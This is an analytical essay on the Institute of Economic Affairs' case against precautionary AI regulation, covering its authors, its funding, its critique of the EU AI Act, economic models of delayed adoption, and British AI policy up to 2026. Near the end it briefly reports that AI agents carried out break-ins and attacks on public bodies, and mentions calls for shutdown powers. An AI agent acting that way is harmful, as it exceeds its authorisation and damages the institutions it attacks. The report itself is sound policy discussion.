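# The Institute of Economic Affairs' free-market case against precautionary AI regulation

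## The Institute, its authors and the ideas they start from

The Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA) is a free-market think tank in Westminster, London. Since 2016 its authors have argued that governments should not write strict rules for artificial intelligence (AI) before anyone has shown that it does harm, that Britain should not copy the European Union, and that fears of mass unemployment are misplaced. They have made this case in a few papers, some blog posts, press statements, newspaper columns and a podcast, a small body of work for so large a question. The IEA has an unusual place in British politics and an unusual way of describing its own opinions, and both affect how a reader should take the argument.

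### A charity with a point of view

Antony Fisher and Oliver Smedley founded the institute in 1955. The economist Friedrich Hayek had talked Fisher out of going into Parliament, advising him that he would have more influence through an organisation that reached intellectuals with reasoned argument. Ralph Harris, the first general director, and Arthur Seldon, who ran the publishing, spent the following decades arguing for markets and against post-war economic planning. Both historians and admirers connect their work with Margaret Thatcher's governments.

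The Institute of Economic Affairs is legally an educational charity. In its annual report for 2024–25, the trustees describe its mission as improving understanding of "the fundamental institutions of a free society", above all the part that markets can play in solving economic and social problems. The institute gets a lot of media coverage for a small organisation. That year its staff made more than 4,000 media appearances and produced 22 publications and 512 videos. It spent about £2.15 million, against an income of £1.34 million.

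The trustees also call the institute "entirely independent of any political party or group", but its two most recent heads were Conservative peers before they took the job. Mark Littlewood, who ran the institute when it commented most on AI, left in 2023. Tom Clougherty succeeded him and stayed until October 2025. Lord Frost, once Britain's chief Brexit negotiator, took over in January 2026 and soon stepped down for personal reasons. Daniel Hannan, a writer and former Member of the European Parliament, has been Director General since 1 June 2026. The Institute of Economic Affairs (2026) said when it announced his appointment that he would give up his post as the Conservative Party's International Secretary and sit in the Lords without a party.

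### Who pays

On its page *Our Supporters*, the IEA names thirteen donors who each gave £5,000 or more in 2024–25. Several are insiders: Bruno Prior is a trustee, and Neil Record and David Myddelton are former chairmen. The rest are mostly charitable trusts and foundations, with an investment firm, Guinness Asset Management, among them. None of the big technology or AI companies is on the list, and the only name with a ring of the trade is a firm called Alternate Cyber Ltd. (The page puts the year's donations at £1.3 million. The register entry Charity Commission's *The Institute of Economic Affairs Limited* has £1.12 million for donations and £1.34 million for income of every kind, so the institute may have copied the wrong line.)

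The list is limited evidence of who funds the institute's writing on AI, because donors may ask to stay off it, it covers a single year, and most of that writing predates that year. For the earlier period, the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Who Funds You FAQ* (2020) breaks down income by type of donor: in 2018 private individuals and small family businesses supplied 37%, foundations and trusts 28%, events 17% and large businesses 14%. But the institute defined a large business as one in the FTSE 350, an index of companies listed in London, so an American technology giant would not obviously fit any of these categories. There is no sign that technology companies pay for the AI writing, but an outsider cannot rule it out.

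British American Tobacco confirmed that it gave the institute £40,000 in 2013, and IEA authors have long campaigned on tobacco regulation. Who Funds You?, a website that grades think tanks on how open they are about their funding, gave the institute its lowest grade, E, in 2022 and raised it to D a year later. In March 2024 the Good Law Project, a campaigning legal group, complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. The commission rejected the complaint within twelve days, but opened a case in May 2025 after the Good Law Project threatened legal action.

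That case dealt with perceptions of political bias, secrecy about funding, and policy positions fixed in advance. The Charity Commission (2025) closed it in November, writing that the institute had shown "a significant change in approach" since changing its leadership in 2023 and now needed to deliver on its plans. It gave the trustees formal advice and said it would keep monitoring them. In a press release headed *Charity Commission clears IEA, again* (2025), the IEA stressed that the regulator had found no wrongdoing and imposed no sanctions, while the Good Law Project told its supporters that the regulator had ordered the institute to act. The institute is right that the commission found no breach of the law, but "clears" is a generous word for a case that ended in formal advice and continued monitoring.

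The institute argued in its 2020 document that people should be free to back a cause without fear, and that its staff have had enough abuse to make donors' worries reasonable. It says funders may support a programme of work but may not influence its conclusions. An unsigned post on the institute's blog, *Who funds you?*, argues that scrutiny should fall on politicians, because they make law and spend public money, while a think tank can do neither unless a politician likes its ideas. The post also borrows an example from the Adam Smith Institute, another free-market think tank, to show how easily a think tank could get round a disclosure rule. It could set up "The Dark Money Trust", send all its donors there, and then name the trust as its only funder.

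Richard Baron, a reader, replied under the post that medical papers routinely state their funding and competing interests, and that a think tank should do the same if it wants its work to count as research. Another reader answered that the institute pays its researchers from general donations, much as a university does. Baron has the stronger argument, though disclosure matters more when readers rely on an author's choice of evidence than when they are reading economic reasoning, which anyone can check without knowing who paid for it.

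### "No corporate view"

The Institute of Economic Affairs states in its 2020 answers, "We do not hold corporate positions on policy," and cites Brexit as proof. Its authors published proposals ranging from the Norwegian model, which keeps a country close to the EU's single market, to global free trade, and its staff split between Remain and Leave. Its authors have also both supported and disputed carbon taxes. The podcast on *Insider*, the institute's Substack newsletter, carries a notice that the views are those of the speakers alone.

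Powerbase's *Institute of Economic Affairs*, a hostile wiki entry, calls the formula a device that lets the institute distance itself from awkward authors when it suits. That is hard to prove, and the disagreements over Brexit were real. But the range of opinion has limits. On his appointment Hannan said that the route to prosperity runs through "deregulation, free trade, sound money and low spending", and Linda Edwards, who chairs the trustees, praised him as a man who "does not merely hold the right views" but persuades others of them. The institute therefore has some idea of what the right views are, although it has no line on particular policies.

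"The IEA's case" on AI is therefore shorthand for arguments that recur among people who share a starting point but are not responsible for what the others wrote. Some come closer than others to speaking for the institute. A press statement from its director of public policy goes to journalists under the institute's name, while a guest's blog post does not.

The checks on quality also differ. Under the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Peer Review Protocol*, outside experts review books, journal articles and Discussion Papers without knowing who wrote them. Academic staff review the Briefings and the Current Controversies series in-house. *Insider* has no peer review, and the trustees say they rely mostly on in-house authors whose work they trust. Much of the AI material is blog posts and press comment, which are not peer reviewed.

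### Precaution and permission

Most of the disagreement over AI rules is about what to do while the risks are uncertain. Under the *precautionary principle*, a possible serious harm justifies restricting an activity before the harm is proven, so the innovator must show that a technology is safe enough. *Permissionless innovation* is the opposite default, under which people may introduce a new technology unless an objector shows a specific harm.

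Rules also differ in timing. *Ex ante* rules set conditions before a product is released, while *ex post* rules, such as liability in court, apply after harm occurs.

Suppose electric scooters appear in a town. A precautionary council keeps them off the streets until their makers have shown that they are safe around pedestrians. A permissionless council lets people ride, watches the hospital figures, and acts if a particular danger shows up. An ex ante rule would require every scooter to have a speed limiter before it can be sold, while under an ex post rule the council would leave the design alone and a court would make a rider who knocks someone down pay for the injury.

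A rule can be ex ante without being precautionary, although the two distinctions tend to coincide and writers on both sides treat them as one. If a council requires speed limiters after ten years of broken wrists, its rule is ex ante but not precautionary, because the harm is already proven. An objection to precaution is therefore not necessarily an objection to every rule that applies before release. This matters for the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law, which sets duties for AI systems according to their assessed risk. Many of those duties apply before a system reaches the market, and how far each is precautionary depends on the evidence behind it.

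Each default also leads to its own kind of mistake. The cautious council may keep out a cheap and useful form of transport, and nobody will count the journeys that people did not make. The permissive council learns of a danger only after people are injured. With scooters, this second mistake is usually bearable, because the injuries happen one at a time and a court can award compensation for them. Waiting to learn does much more damage when the harm is very large or irreversible.

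### Hayek and Schumpeter

The preference for permission rests on two ideas from twentieth-century economics. Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy runs on is *dispersed* among millions of people. Much of it is local and short-lived, such as which line has stopped selling or which machine could take another shift. Prices combine this knowledge. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, and people who have never heard of the mine use less of it. Hayek thought no planner could collect all of it, and he called the belief that one could "the fatal conceit", a phrase Hannan used on his appointment. Joseph Schumpeter argued that capitalism grows through *creative destruction*, in which new products and methods ruin old firms and trades. Ryan Khurana began the second half of his February 2017 essay on automation for the institute with Schumpeter.

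Applied to AI, Hayek's idea suggests that officials who write rules for a product few people have used yet are guessing how people will use it. Schumpeter's suggests that job losses are part of how an economy gets richer, and are not in themselves a reason to slow AI down. Both ideas have limits. Hayek was writing about knowledge that somebody already has, so prices cannot yet reflect a fault in a new system that even its makers do not understand. Schumpeter described whole economies over decades, and long-run growth does little for a fifty-year-old whose trade has just disappeared.

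The institute's authors also differ in how they use these ideas. In a May 2026 essay for *Insider*, Ben Southwood accepts that prices carry information but denies that this is what matters most about capitalism. He points out that companies mostly run themselves internally by command, much as planners would. In his view, the system works because planners who do well get more capital and those who do badly get less.

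### The writing on AI, 2016 to 2026

The institute's early posts under the tags *Artificial Intelligence* and *automation* were mainly about jobs. Regulation became a subject of its own in April 2018, when Khurana answered a report by a House of Lords committee. Len Shackleton, the institute's Editorial Fellow, published his paper on work the same year and discussed it on the podcast *Robocalypse Now?*. The next group of publications came in October 2023, when Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, gave a speech on AI safety. Matthew Lesh, the institute's public policy director, responded with the statement *AI overregulation risks human progress*, and Littlewood wrote a column for *The Times* that the institute publicised as *The UK risks leading the world in overregulating tech*.

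| Date | Author | Title |
|---|---|---|
| 7 September 2016 | Allie Sadler | Robotics and Artificial Intelligence – Game Changer or Game Ender? |
| 20 September 2016 | Allie Sadler | Will robots and Artificial Intelligence 'steal' our jobs? |
| 8 and 13 February 2017 | Ryan Khurana | Artificial Intelligence, automation and the labour market (two parts) |
| 9 April 2018 | Tim Harford | What we get wrong about technology |
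| 18 April 2018 | Ryan Khurana | Lords' report recommendations would make the UK technology sector less competitive |
| 26 April 2018 | Philip Booth | No – automation will not make Marx 'relevant again' |
| 11 May 2018 | Don Boudreaux | Fear and economic fallacies |
| 2018 | Len Shackleton | Robocalypse Now? |
| 16 January 2020 | Andrew Lilico | What policy questions will be created by driverless cars? |
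| 20 October 2020 | Ryan E. Long | Facial recognition technology, and implications for free speech |
| October 2023 | Matthew Lesh | AI overregulation risks human progress |
| About 30 October 2023 | Mark Littlewood | The UK risks leading the world in overregulating tech |

Victoria Hewson's reply to the European Commission, on its plans for AI rules, belongs between Shackleton's paper and the comment of 2023.

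Since then the institute seems to have given AI less attention. None of the nine newest posts on the *IEA Blog* in early December 2026, which go back to January, has AI in its title. They cover subjects such as property rights in space, Viennese housing, slum clearance and the price of high-speed rail. The five latest papers listed in EconPapers' *IEA Discussion Papers*, on subjects including reparations and the Laffer curve, don't mention AI in their titles either. The institute has moved much of its shorter writing to *Insider*, where the newest items in mid-May 2026 were Southwood's essay and a podcast about political turmoil and the bond market. Its staff also write for newspapers and appear on other people's programmes, so they may still be discussing AI there. But the pieces that set out the argument at any length date from 2023 or earlier, before the AI Act became law and before most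 of the relevant evidence appeared.

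## The argument against precautionary and EU-style regulation

The institute's most detailed writing on AI rules is *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a three-page paper by Victoria Hewson, then the IEA's Head of Regulatory Affairs. It responds to a White Paper that the European Commission, the EU's executive, published in February 2020 with its plans for what became the AI Act. Hewson's paper is undated, but it mentions recovery from the coronavirus pandemic, and a web address in its footnotes carries a time stamp of 21 May 2020. She must therefore have finished it in late May or June 2020, four years before the Act became law. She was criticising early plans, and some of her objections fit the finished law better than others.

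### Hewson's reply to the White Paper

The Commission claimed that "lack of trust" was a main reason Europeans were slow to take up AI. Hewson answered that if distrust were the obstacle, European customers would choose products built to EU rules, and products from elsewhere would not sell. The Commission would then not need its plan to impose those rules on foreign suppliers. She suspected that the real aim was "technological sovereignty", another goal in the White Paper, and thought parts of the plan came close to protectionism.

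This works for buyers who can tell a carefully built system from a carelessly built one, and less well for those who cannot. It fails when the person at risk is not the buyer. For example, an employer picks the software that sorts job applications, and the applicants have no say.

Hewson and the Commission both accepted that EU law on data protection, discrimination, consumer rights and product safety already covered AI. The Commission worried that opaque systems make those laws harder to enforce. Hewson replied that new rules should not duplicate old ones. For example, firms that process data must already be able to prove that they comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), so she argued that a second duty to keep records would make AI less attractive than simpler software. She also blamed some existing law for Europe's lag, including the 2019 Copyright Directive's terms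 for text and data mining and Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions. She therefore cited the GDPR both as a reason why new rules are unnecessary and as a hindrance to AI.

The Commission proposed to classify an AI application as high-risk if it was in a risky sector and the particular use was likely to create significant risks. Hewson wrote that critics might find this "somewhat tautological". The Commission also reserved the right to treat some uses as high-risk in any sector, which removed much of the certainty a fixed list was meant to give. Its examples of risky sectors, such as healthcare and transport, were ones where it hoped AI would make the most progress.

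High-risk systems would need certification, much as medical devices do, covering matters such as training data, records, accuracy and human oversight. Hewson thought most of these features were desirable, so she expected customers to demand them from suppliers anyway. She reasonably complained that the Commission had not shown where the market was failing to provide them. But she read too much into the plan when she warned that a human would have to approve every output before it took effect, which would defeat the purpose of using AI. She herself quoted the Commission's remark that the type and degree of oversight may vary from case to case.

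Hewson did want some rules. She thought a framework should focus on explainability, meaning that people can find out why a system produced a given result, and rely on industry standards as much as on regulation. She also wanted clear liability, so that anyone who suffered a loss could get redress. She expected the market to take care of the rest once explainability and liability were settled.

Liability helps only if an injured person can show what went wrong. The Commission had warned in a report published with the White Paper that people harmed by AI might struggle to get compensation. The records that Hewson wanted to keep light are the evidence they would need. The EU has since dropped a proposed directive on AI liability but kept its revised law on defective products, which covers software.

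### The argument in five steps

Hewson's objections and her colleagues' writings together form a general argument against precaution. Its steps are spread across several pieces, and the order here is a reconstruction.

1. *Delay costs benefits.* Matthew Lesh made this point in his October 2023 statement for the Institute of Economic Affairs, with self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and personalised learning as his examples.
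2. *Regulators know too little.* Hewson argued that prescriptive rules stop developers and users from reaching better solutions, and that a single European rulebook stops countries from learning from one another.
3. *Existing law already covers much of the danger.* This is Hewson's point too.
4. *Compliance costs weigh most on small firms.* Mani Basharzad, a Research Associate at the institute, argues that early rules protect established firms and keep out new ones. He does so in FEE's *We Need to Do Nothing About AI* (2026), an article for an American free-market group, the Foundation for Economic Education.
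5. *Investment goes elsewhere.* Lesh warned that overregulation would put off foreign investors and make Britain "an AI backwater". Hewson feared that European firms would fall further behind.

Lesh also discussed the subject with Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, on the Institute of Economic Affairs podcast *Should we regulate AI?* Thierer wrote *Permissionless Innovation* and is probably the best-known advocate of that default. But people at the IEA have made all five points in their own writing, so no step of the argument depends on him.

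Self-driving cars are the easiest case for the first step. Andrew Lilico, writing for the institute in January 2020, expected them to be among the most transformative technologies for decades. *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, an article hostile to the Act in the newsletter Silicon Continent, puts the reduction in accidents, deaths and injuries at 91%. If that is even roughly right, a rule that keeps such cars off the road for a year leads to deaths they would have prevented, although nobody can identify the people who would have been saved.

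The evidence on investment is harder to interpret. Hewson cited a 2019 list of the world's 100 leading AI start-ups, of which 65 were American and 15 European. Of those 15, eight were in Britain, one was in Switzerland and six were in the EU. But the gap between America and Europe opened before the EU had any AI-specific law, so it isn't evidence of what such a law does. The older rules Hewson complained about could explain the gap, but so could a shortage of capital, equally well.

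Lesh and Basharzad also differ on how much evidence a government needs before it acts. Lesh accepts that safety measures will be necessary for specific problems as they arise. Basharzad sets a much higher bar. He allows for intervention when there is a genuine market failure, but wants governments to do nothing until there is clear evidence of widespread economic harm.

### When delay is worth its price

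All five steps concern the costs of precaution, but whether those costs are justified depends on how much precaution reduces the risk of harm. Suppose that delaying an AI system would lose £20 billion in benefits, and that the harm people fear would cost £1,000 billion, about a third of what Britain produces in a year. These figures are illustrative and not the IEA's. The delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of harm by more than two percentage points (20/1,000).

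The calculation depends on how much the delay reduces the risk, whatever the initial risk. If the delay cuts the risk of a £1,000 billion harm from 10% to 9%, it saves £10 billion on average and costs £20 billion. If it cuts the risk from 5% to 1%, it saves £40 billion. This helps the IEA's case, since a regulator cannot justify a delay merely by describing a frightening risk. But the reduction needed to justify the delay shrinks as the harm grows. For a harm of £10,000 billion it is 0.2 percentage points, and nobody can estimate the effect of a rule on a new technology that precisely.

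A delay may also change what people learn. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) modelled this with a single planner who chooses how widely society adopts AI in each of two periods. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit *b*. If AI is harmful, each unit also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The planner starts with a probability *µ* that AI is harmful. If the planner cannot learn more, they should adopt AI only if *b* is greater than *µd*.

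Gans then assumes that harm is discovered through use. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the rate of adoption, *x*, so the planner learns nothing without adoption and learns for certain with full adoption. If no harm appears, the planner lowers the estimated probability that AI is harmful from *µ* to *µ*(1 − *x*)/(1 − *µx*).

When the planner can reverse adoption, full adoption is worth *b* − *µd* in the first period plus *δ*(1 − *µ*)*b* in the second, where *δ* is the weight given to the future. The second term includes no damage because the planner stops if AI proves harmful. The total is positive if *µ* is below (1 + *δ*)*b*/(*d* + *δb*), a higher limit than *b*/*d*. A moderately pessimistic planner should therefore go ahead, accepting a likely loss in the first period to learn whether AI is harmful.

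When adoption is irreversible, a harmful system goes on doing damage in the second period, and even an optimist may have reason to hold back. The table applies the model to a case where the damage is four times the benefit and *δ* is 0.9. (The January 2024 draft has a minus sign for a plus in the limit for reversible adoption, and its formula for partial adoption is also wrong. The entries here follow from the payoffs that Gans defines.)

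| Chance that AI is harmful | Best first-period adoption with no learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full | Full | Full |
| 20% | Full | Full | About two-thirds |
| 35% | None | Full | None |
| 50% | None | None | None |

At 35%, the best policy is full adoption if the planner can undo the decision and no adoption if the planner can't. Gans also considers "lab learning", in which testers find faults without any public use. Adoption then provides no extra information, so learning is never a reason to adopt sooner, and it can be a reason to wait if adoption is irreversible. Gans was answering a case for delay by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who had assumed this kind of learning.

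The IEA's argument in effect belongs in the reversible column. That column fits a hiring tool that a company can withdraw the day after a fault is found much better than it fits a model whose files anyone can download and keep. It also assumes that somebody notices the harm. A rejected applicant may never find out that software was to blame, so a government that prefers to learn from experience needs good records and reporting. Gans's model leaves out competition between firms and the concentration of power. It also includes no harm great enough to destroy the second period, when the planner is supposed to use what was learned in the first.

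### Replies from the other side

Vian Bakir of Bangor University argues that advocates of permissionless innovation present precaution as Luddism and so force a false choice between innovation and regulation. She makes this argument in Emotional AI's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, a summary of her 2021 white paper with Gilad Rosner of the IoT Privacy Forum. Her example is the draft AI Act, which would have banned a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, but left many other systems to voluntary codes and transparency duties, which are compatible with permissionless innovation.

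The complaint about caricature fairly applies to Lesh's talk of "fear mongering", but not to Hewson, who wanted transparency and objected to the high-risk rules. A law can also mix the two approaches and still require too much in its strict part.

Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, defend the Act with the *Collingridge dilemma*, which David Collingridge described in 1980. People can easily change a young technology but cannot foresee its harms, and by the time the harms are plain, change is slow and expensive. This dilemma is close to Gans's irreversible case and is the best reason not to simply wait.

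Their historical examples are less helpful to them. They credit regulation with cutting the risk of a fatal crash from one in 25,000 departures in 1959 to one in 29 million, but aircraft and engines also improved greatly over those decades. The United States tightened its drug trials after thalidomide had injured more than 10,000 babies, so that rule followed a proven harm, as the IEA's authors would prefer. And a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a secretive system for detecting welfare fraud, in 2020 under existing human rights law. (They add that the ruling brought down the Dutch government, which in fact resigned over a separate childcare benefits scandal.)

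Meyers (2025) makes a more careful argument in *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*. He points out that most AI applications face few duties under the Act, and that providers of high-risk systems need only reduce risks as far as is reasonable. But he finds the categories crude, because every system that evaluates what students have learned counts as high-risk. The European Commission can also add new high-risk uses later, which might ruin an investment made in good faith, and national authorities may interpret the same words differently. Hewson had raised the same worry about legal certainty five years earlier. Meyers adds that technology firms have occasionally slowed the release of AI features in Europe, at least partly because of the Act, although he thinks other factors matter much more to Europe's weak growth.

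One can also accept that regulators know too little and still want regulation. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) consider fixed barriers unrealistic for AI and prefer a flexible "leash", a management-based approach that emphasises how firms manage their own risks.

### What has become of the AI Act

The EU revised the AI Act before most of its high-risk rules took effect. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the dates.

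| Part of the Act | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Original list of banned practices | In effect since February 2025 |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | In effect since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| Transparency rules | In effect since August 2026, with a transition until 2 December for some older systems that generate content |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material | In effect since 2 December 2026 |
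| Rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products | Postponed from August 2027 to August 2028 |

The delays come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect in late July. It reduces the duty to ensure that staff understand AI to a duty to support their learning. It also narrows the definition of a safety component, so fewer systems count as high-risk, and extends the relief for small businesses to somewhat larger ones. The law firm Reed Smith's guide, *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, gives the new limits as 750 employees and €150 million in turnover. The regulation removes machinery from the high-risk regime but keeps toys, lifts and medical devices in it. The list of high-risk uses has not changed.

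In the preamble, EU lawmakers concede that the burden of compliance has been "heavier than expected", which partly bears out Hewson's warning. But the lawmakers blame late technical standards and slow national preparations, and they say they do not want to lower the level of protection. They have not accepted that the duties themselves are wrong. No one can yet measure what the high-risk duties cost or prevent, because they have not yet applied.

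The late standards are also awkward for Hewson, who wanted to rely heavily on standards developed by industry. Firms have a large say in the European standards bodies that missed the August 2025 deadline.

The new bans follow a pattern that Lesh could accept, since lawmakers added them after "nudification" apps had spread and done harm. But waiting has a drawback, because victims cannot get back every copy of an image even if a regulator takes the app off the market. The EU also loosened some rules and tightened others in the same law, which does not quite match the regulatory ratchet that Littlewood predicted for Britain.

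The sharpest recent support for the IEA's view of the Act comes from Gabriele Mazzini, the draft's principal author, who told a Swiss newspaper in September 2025 that alarmism and time pressure do not produce solid laws. The IEA itself has apparently published no substantial comment on the Act since it became law. Basharzad's 2026 article answers an open letter by economists and does not discuss the EU.

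The best academic support for the argument about regulators' knowledge comes from a comparison with the United States. *A question of style?* (Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein, 2026) finds that the EU tried to anticipate risks with one comprehensive set of rules, which left it little room to adapt. American lawmakers tend to act when a specific risk is clearly present, often state by state, and can copy what works elsewhere. Trein says in a statement that adjusting the European system to new evidence has proved harder than repealing parts of it (University of Exeter, *EU's AI "guardrails" cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns*). Hewson had made a similar case for learning from competing jurisdictions.

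But Harcourt and colleagues judge America's approach *more* stringent in practice than the EU's, because the states have passed binding laws on matters such as deepfakes and election integrity that are easier to enforce than the AI Act. Their findings support rules that are specific and easy to revise, whereas Basharzad advises doing nothing.

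## Responses to British AI safety policy and the AI Safety Summits

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, so the IEA's writers on British policy have mostly argued against proposals and the consequences they feared. They criticised a 2018 parliamentary report, a 2023 plan to license AI models, and the policy Rishi Sunak set out before his summit at Bletchley Park later that year.

### Khurana and the House of Lords

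In April 2018 a House of Lords committee published *AI in the UK: Ready, Willing and Able?*, a report on how Britain could lead in AI. Ryan Khurana replied within days in *Lords' report recommendations would make the UK technology sector less competitive*. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market group, published the piece first, and the IEA then republished it on its blog. Khurana welcomed some of the committee's ideas, including wider use of AI in the National Health Service, more visas for skilled technologists and the release of public data to private firms, but opposed its recommendations on data, explainability and bias.

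The peers wanted the government to review the "potential monopolisation of data" by big technology companies. Khurana argued that this was not a monopoly, because the peers had named seven such companies, each with its own data. He also argued that skill in using data matters more than having a lot of it. Google, for example, overtook older search engines with more users and data because its product was better.

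The point about seven companies is weaker than it looks, because search records are no substitute for purchase records, and each company could be the only one holding its kind of data. But events have favoured his wider argument. OpenAI and Anthropic, which now compete with Google to build the most capable models, were not among the seven, although both have relied heavily on money and computing power from companies that were.

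The committee admitted that its recommendation on explainability would be technically difficult for deep neural networks, the technique behind most recent progress. Khurana took this as an admission that the recommendation would delay the adoption of the newest systems. Victoria Hewson, another of the institute's authors, took a different view two years later and wanted explainability at the centre of any framework for AI.

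To deal with bias, the peers proposed public money for auditing tools and more oversight of data sets. Khurana answered that small firms have smaller data sets, which are more prone to bias, so oversight would put them at a disadvantage and entrench the largest firms. He preferred to let firms learn by doing. But if small firms' data is more biased, detecting that bias is the purpose of an audit, and publicly funded tools would help the firms least able to build their own. Khurana's reliance on the size of data sets is also awkward, because he had played it down earlier.

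### Lesh on developers who ask for rules

The government did not adopt the peers' more interventionist ideas. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how ministers had settled on a "pro-innovation" strategy by 2022. Existing regulators would lightly supervise how people used AI, and nobody would regulate the technology itself. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made many people doubt that this was enough.

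At the end of May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and many others signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Matthew Lesh replied the same week in the London newspaper *City A.M.* His column is titled *Let's be honest, we shouldn't take those predicting the AI doomsday too seriously* online, and the Institute of Economic Affairs publicised it as *Death by AI: a regulatory sham*.

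Lesh complained that developers and experts were "urging policymakers to follow their regulatory diktats". He saw no plausible way for a computer system to end humanity, and he thought the proposed rules would suit the companies proposing them. Microsoft had suggested a licensing system in which developers would give notice before building a model, assess its risks, have it tested inside and outside the company, and monitor it afterwards. Lesh expected this to delay a product like ChatGPT for months or years. He also expected large companies to develop "cosy relationships with regulators" while start-ups struggled with the cost.

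"Sham" suggests that the warnings were a pretence. Lesh does not go that far in his own text, and the charge would be hard to defend, because academics with no model to sell, such as Yoshua Bengio, signed the same statement. A company's interest in a rule is a good reason to check how the rule works, but it is not evidence about whether the danger exists. The point about incumbents is stronger as an objection to licensing, though how strong depends on who needs a licence. A rule that covers only models costing hundreds of millions of pounds to train would exempt almost every start-up, except the few that hope to rival OpenAI.

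Lesh also wrote that policymakers are "largely powerless to resist the march of AI", but ended by warning against people who would "regulate it out of existence". Both claims can be true if he meant a single country, since Britain could drive AI companies away without slowing them down elsewhere. But read that way, his argument is against one country acting alone, and it does not exclude regulation that many countries adopt together.

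### The Bletchley summit

Sunak hoped to organise that kind of cooperation. In June 2023 he said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home, of global AI safety regulation", according to Dods Political Intelligence's *Unlocking innovation* (2024). In his speech of 26 October he warned that humanity could lose control of a superintelligent AI, but said Britain would not rush to regulate. He announced an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models and, according to Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023), a £100 million fund for AI in the life sciences and healthcare.

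The first AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries signed the Bletchley Declaration (Potter and Rainford, 2023, *Global AI regulation*). They agreed to identify shared risks and develop their own risk-based policies, but the declaration was not binding. The AI Safety Institute, which Labour later renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), has probably been the more lasting result. Further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and Delhi.

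In a statement for the Institute of Economic Affairs on the day of the speech, Lesh praised Sunak for "not rushing to regulate", so his warning about "precautionary overregulation" applied to possible future rules. (The institute's website also shows the date 20 January 2026 on its copy, more than two years after the speech.) Lesh compared AI to the fire that Prometheus gave humanity, a force for both good and evil. Between the column and the statement, he took a position on most of the options then under discussion.

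| Option | Lesh's view | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing existing law | Accepts | Existing regulators can tackle harms |
| Safety features and self-governance by developers | Accepts | Developers should do this themselves |
| New safety measures | Accepts | For specific problems, as they arise |
| Licensing of AI models | Rejects | Delays benefits and protects large firms |
| A single AI regulator | Rejects | Heavy-handed and bad for innovation |
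| A six-month pause | Rejects | Drives work underground and helps China and Russia |

Lesh therefore objected to making developers wait for official permission and to acting on dangers that nobody had yet seen, but not to safety testing itself.

### Littlewood's ratchet

A few days later, Mark Littlewood, then the IEA's Director General, predicted in *The Times* that Britain would start with "a fairly balanced approach" and then "apply a ratchet effect to become ever more risk-averse" (the IEA published the passage as *Mark Littlewood writes in The Times*). He expected Britain to become "the world leader in AI regulation", which was close to what Sunak had said he wanted, but perhaps with no gain in safety. Littlewood was less dismissive than Lesh about the largest dangers, and described "extinguishing existential threats" as part of a difficult balance.

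His evidence was the government's treatment of other technologies. The Cato Institute (2023), an American free-market think tank, had made a similar case that September, citing the Online Safety Bill, a bill on digital markets and the competition authority's handling of technology mergers to argue that British governments talked about deregulation while legislating for more regulation.

For more than two years, AI policy did not follow the pattern. Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Eighteen months later, Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that favours stronger rules, complained in *Great public expectations* that the government had proposed no bill and that the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had ruled out a "big all-encompassing" one. Sunak had softened too.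 In November 2025 he told the columnist Parmy Olson that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate" (Olson 2025, *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*).

The King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which set out the government's programme, also contained no plan to regulate AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes in its *Regulatory Outlook* that ministers instead proposed a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would temporarily relax some existing rules to let businesses test AI products. According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), when peers debated AI regulation on 4 June, the government's spokesperson agreed with them that "regulation and growth are not a trade-off" and cited the same bill as proof.

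Pressure grew over the summer after AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, were involved in a series of break-ins. *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) describes reports of attacks by American companies' agents on public bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. In September, members of the Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told an interviewer that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", arguing that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that this was an overstatement. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks being sued by the owners, but this is not a ban on developing models.

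By then ministers had already begun to tighten the rules through a bill on another subject, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which concerns essential services such as energy and health. In August the government added powers to stop those services buying from risky technology suppliers, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*. The cybersecurity minister, Liz Lloyd, summed up the precautionary principle when she said that ministers could now "act before a threat materialises" (Martin, 2026).

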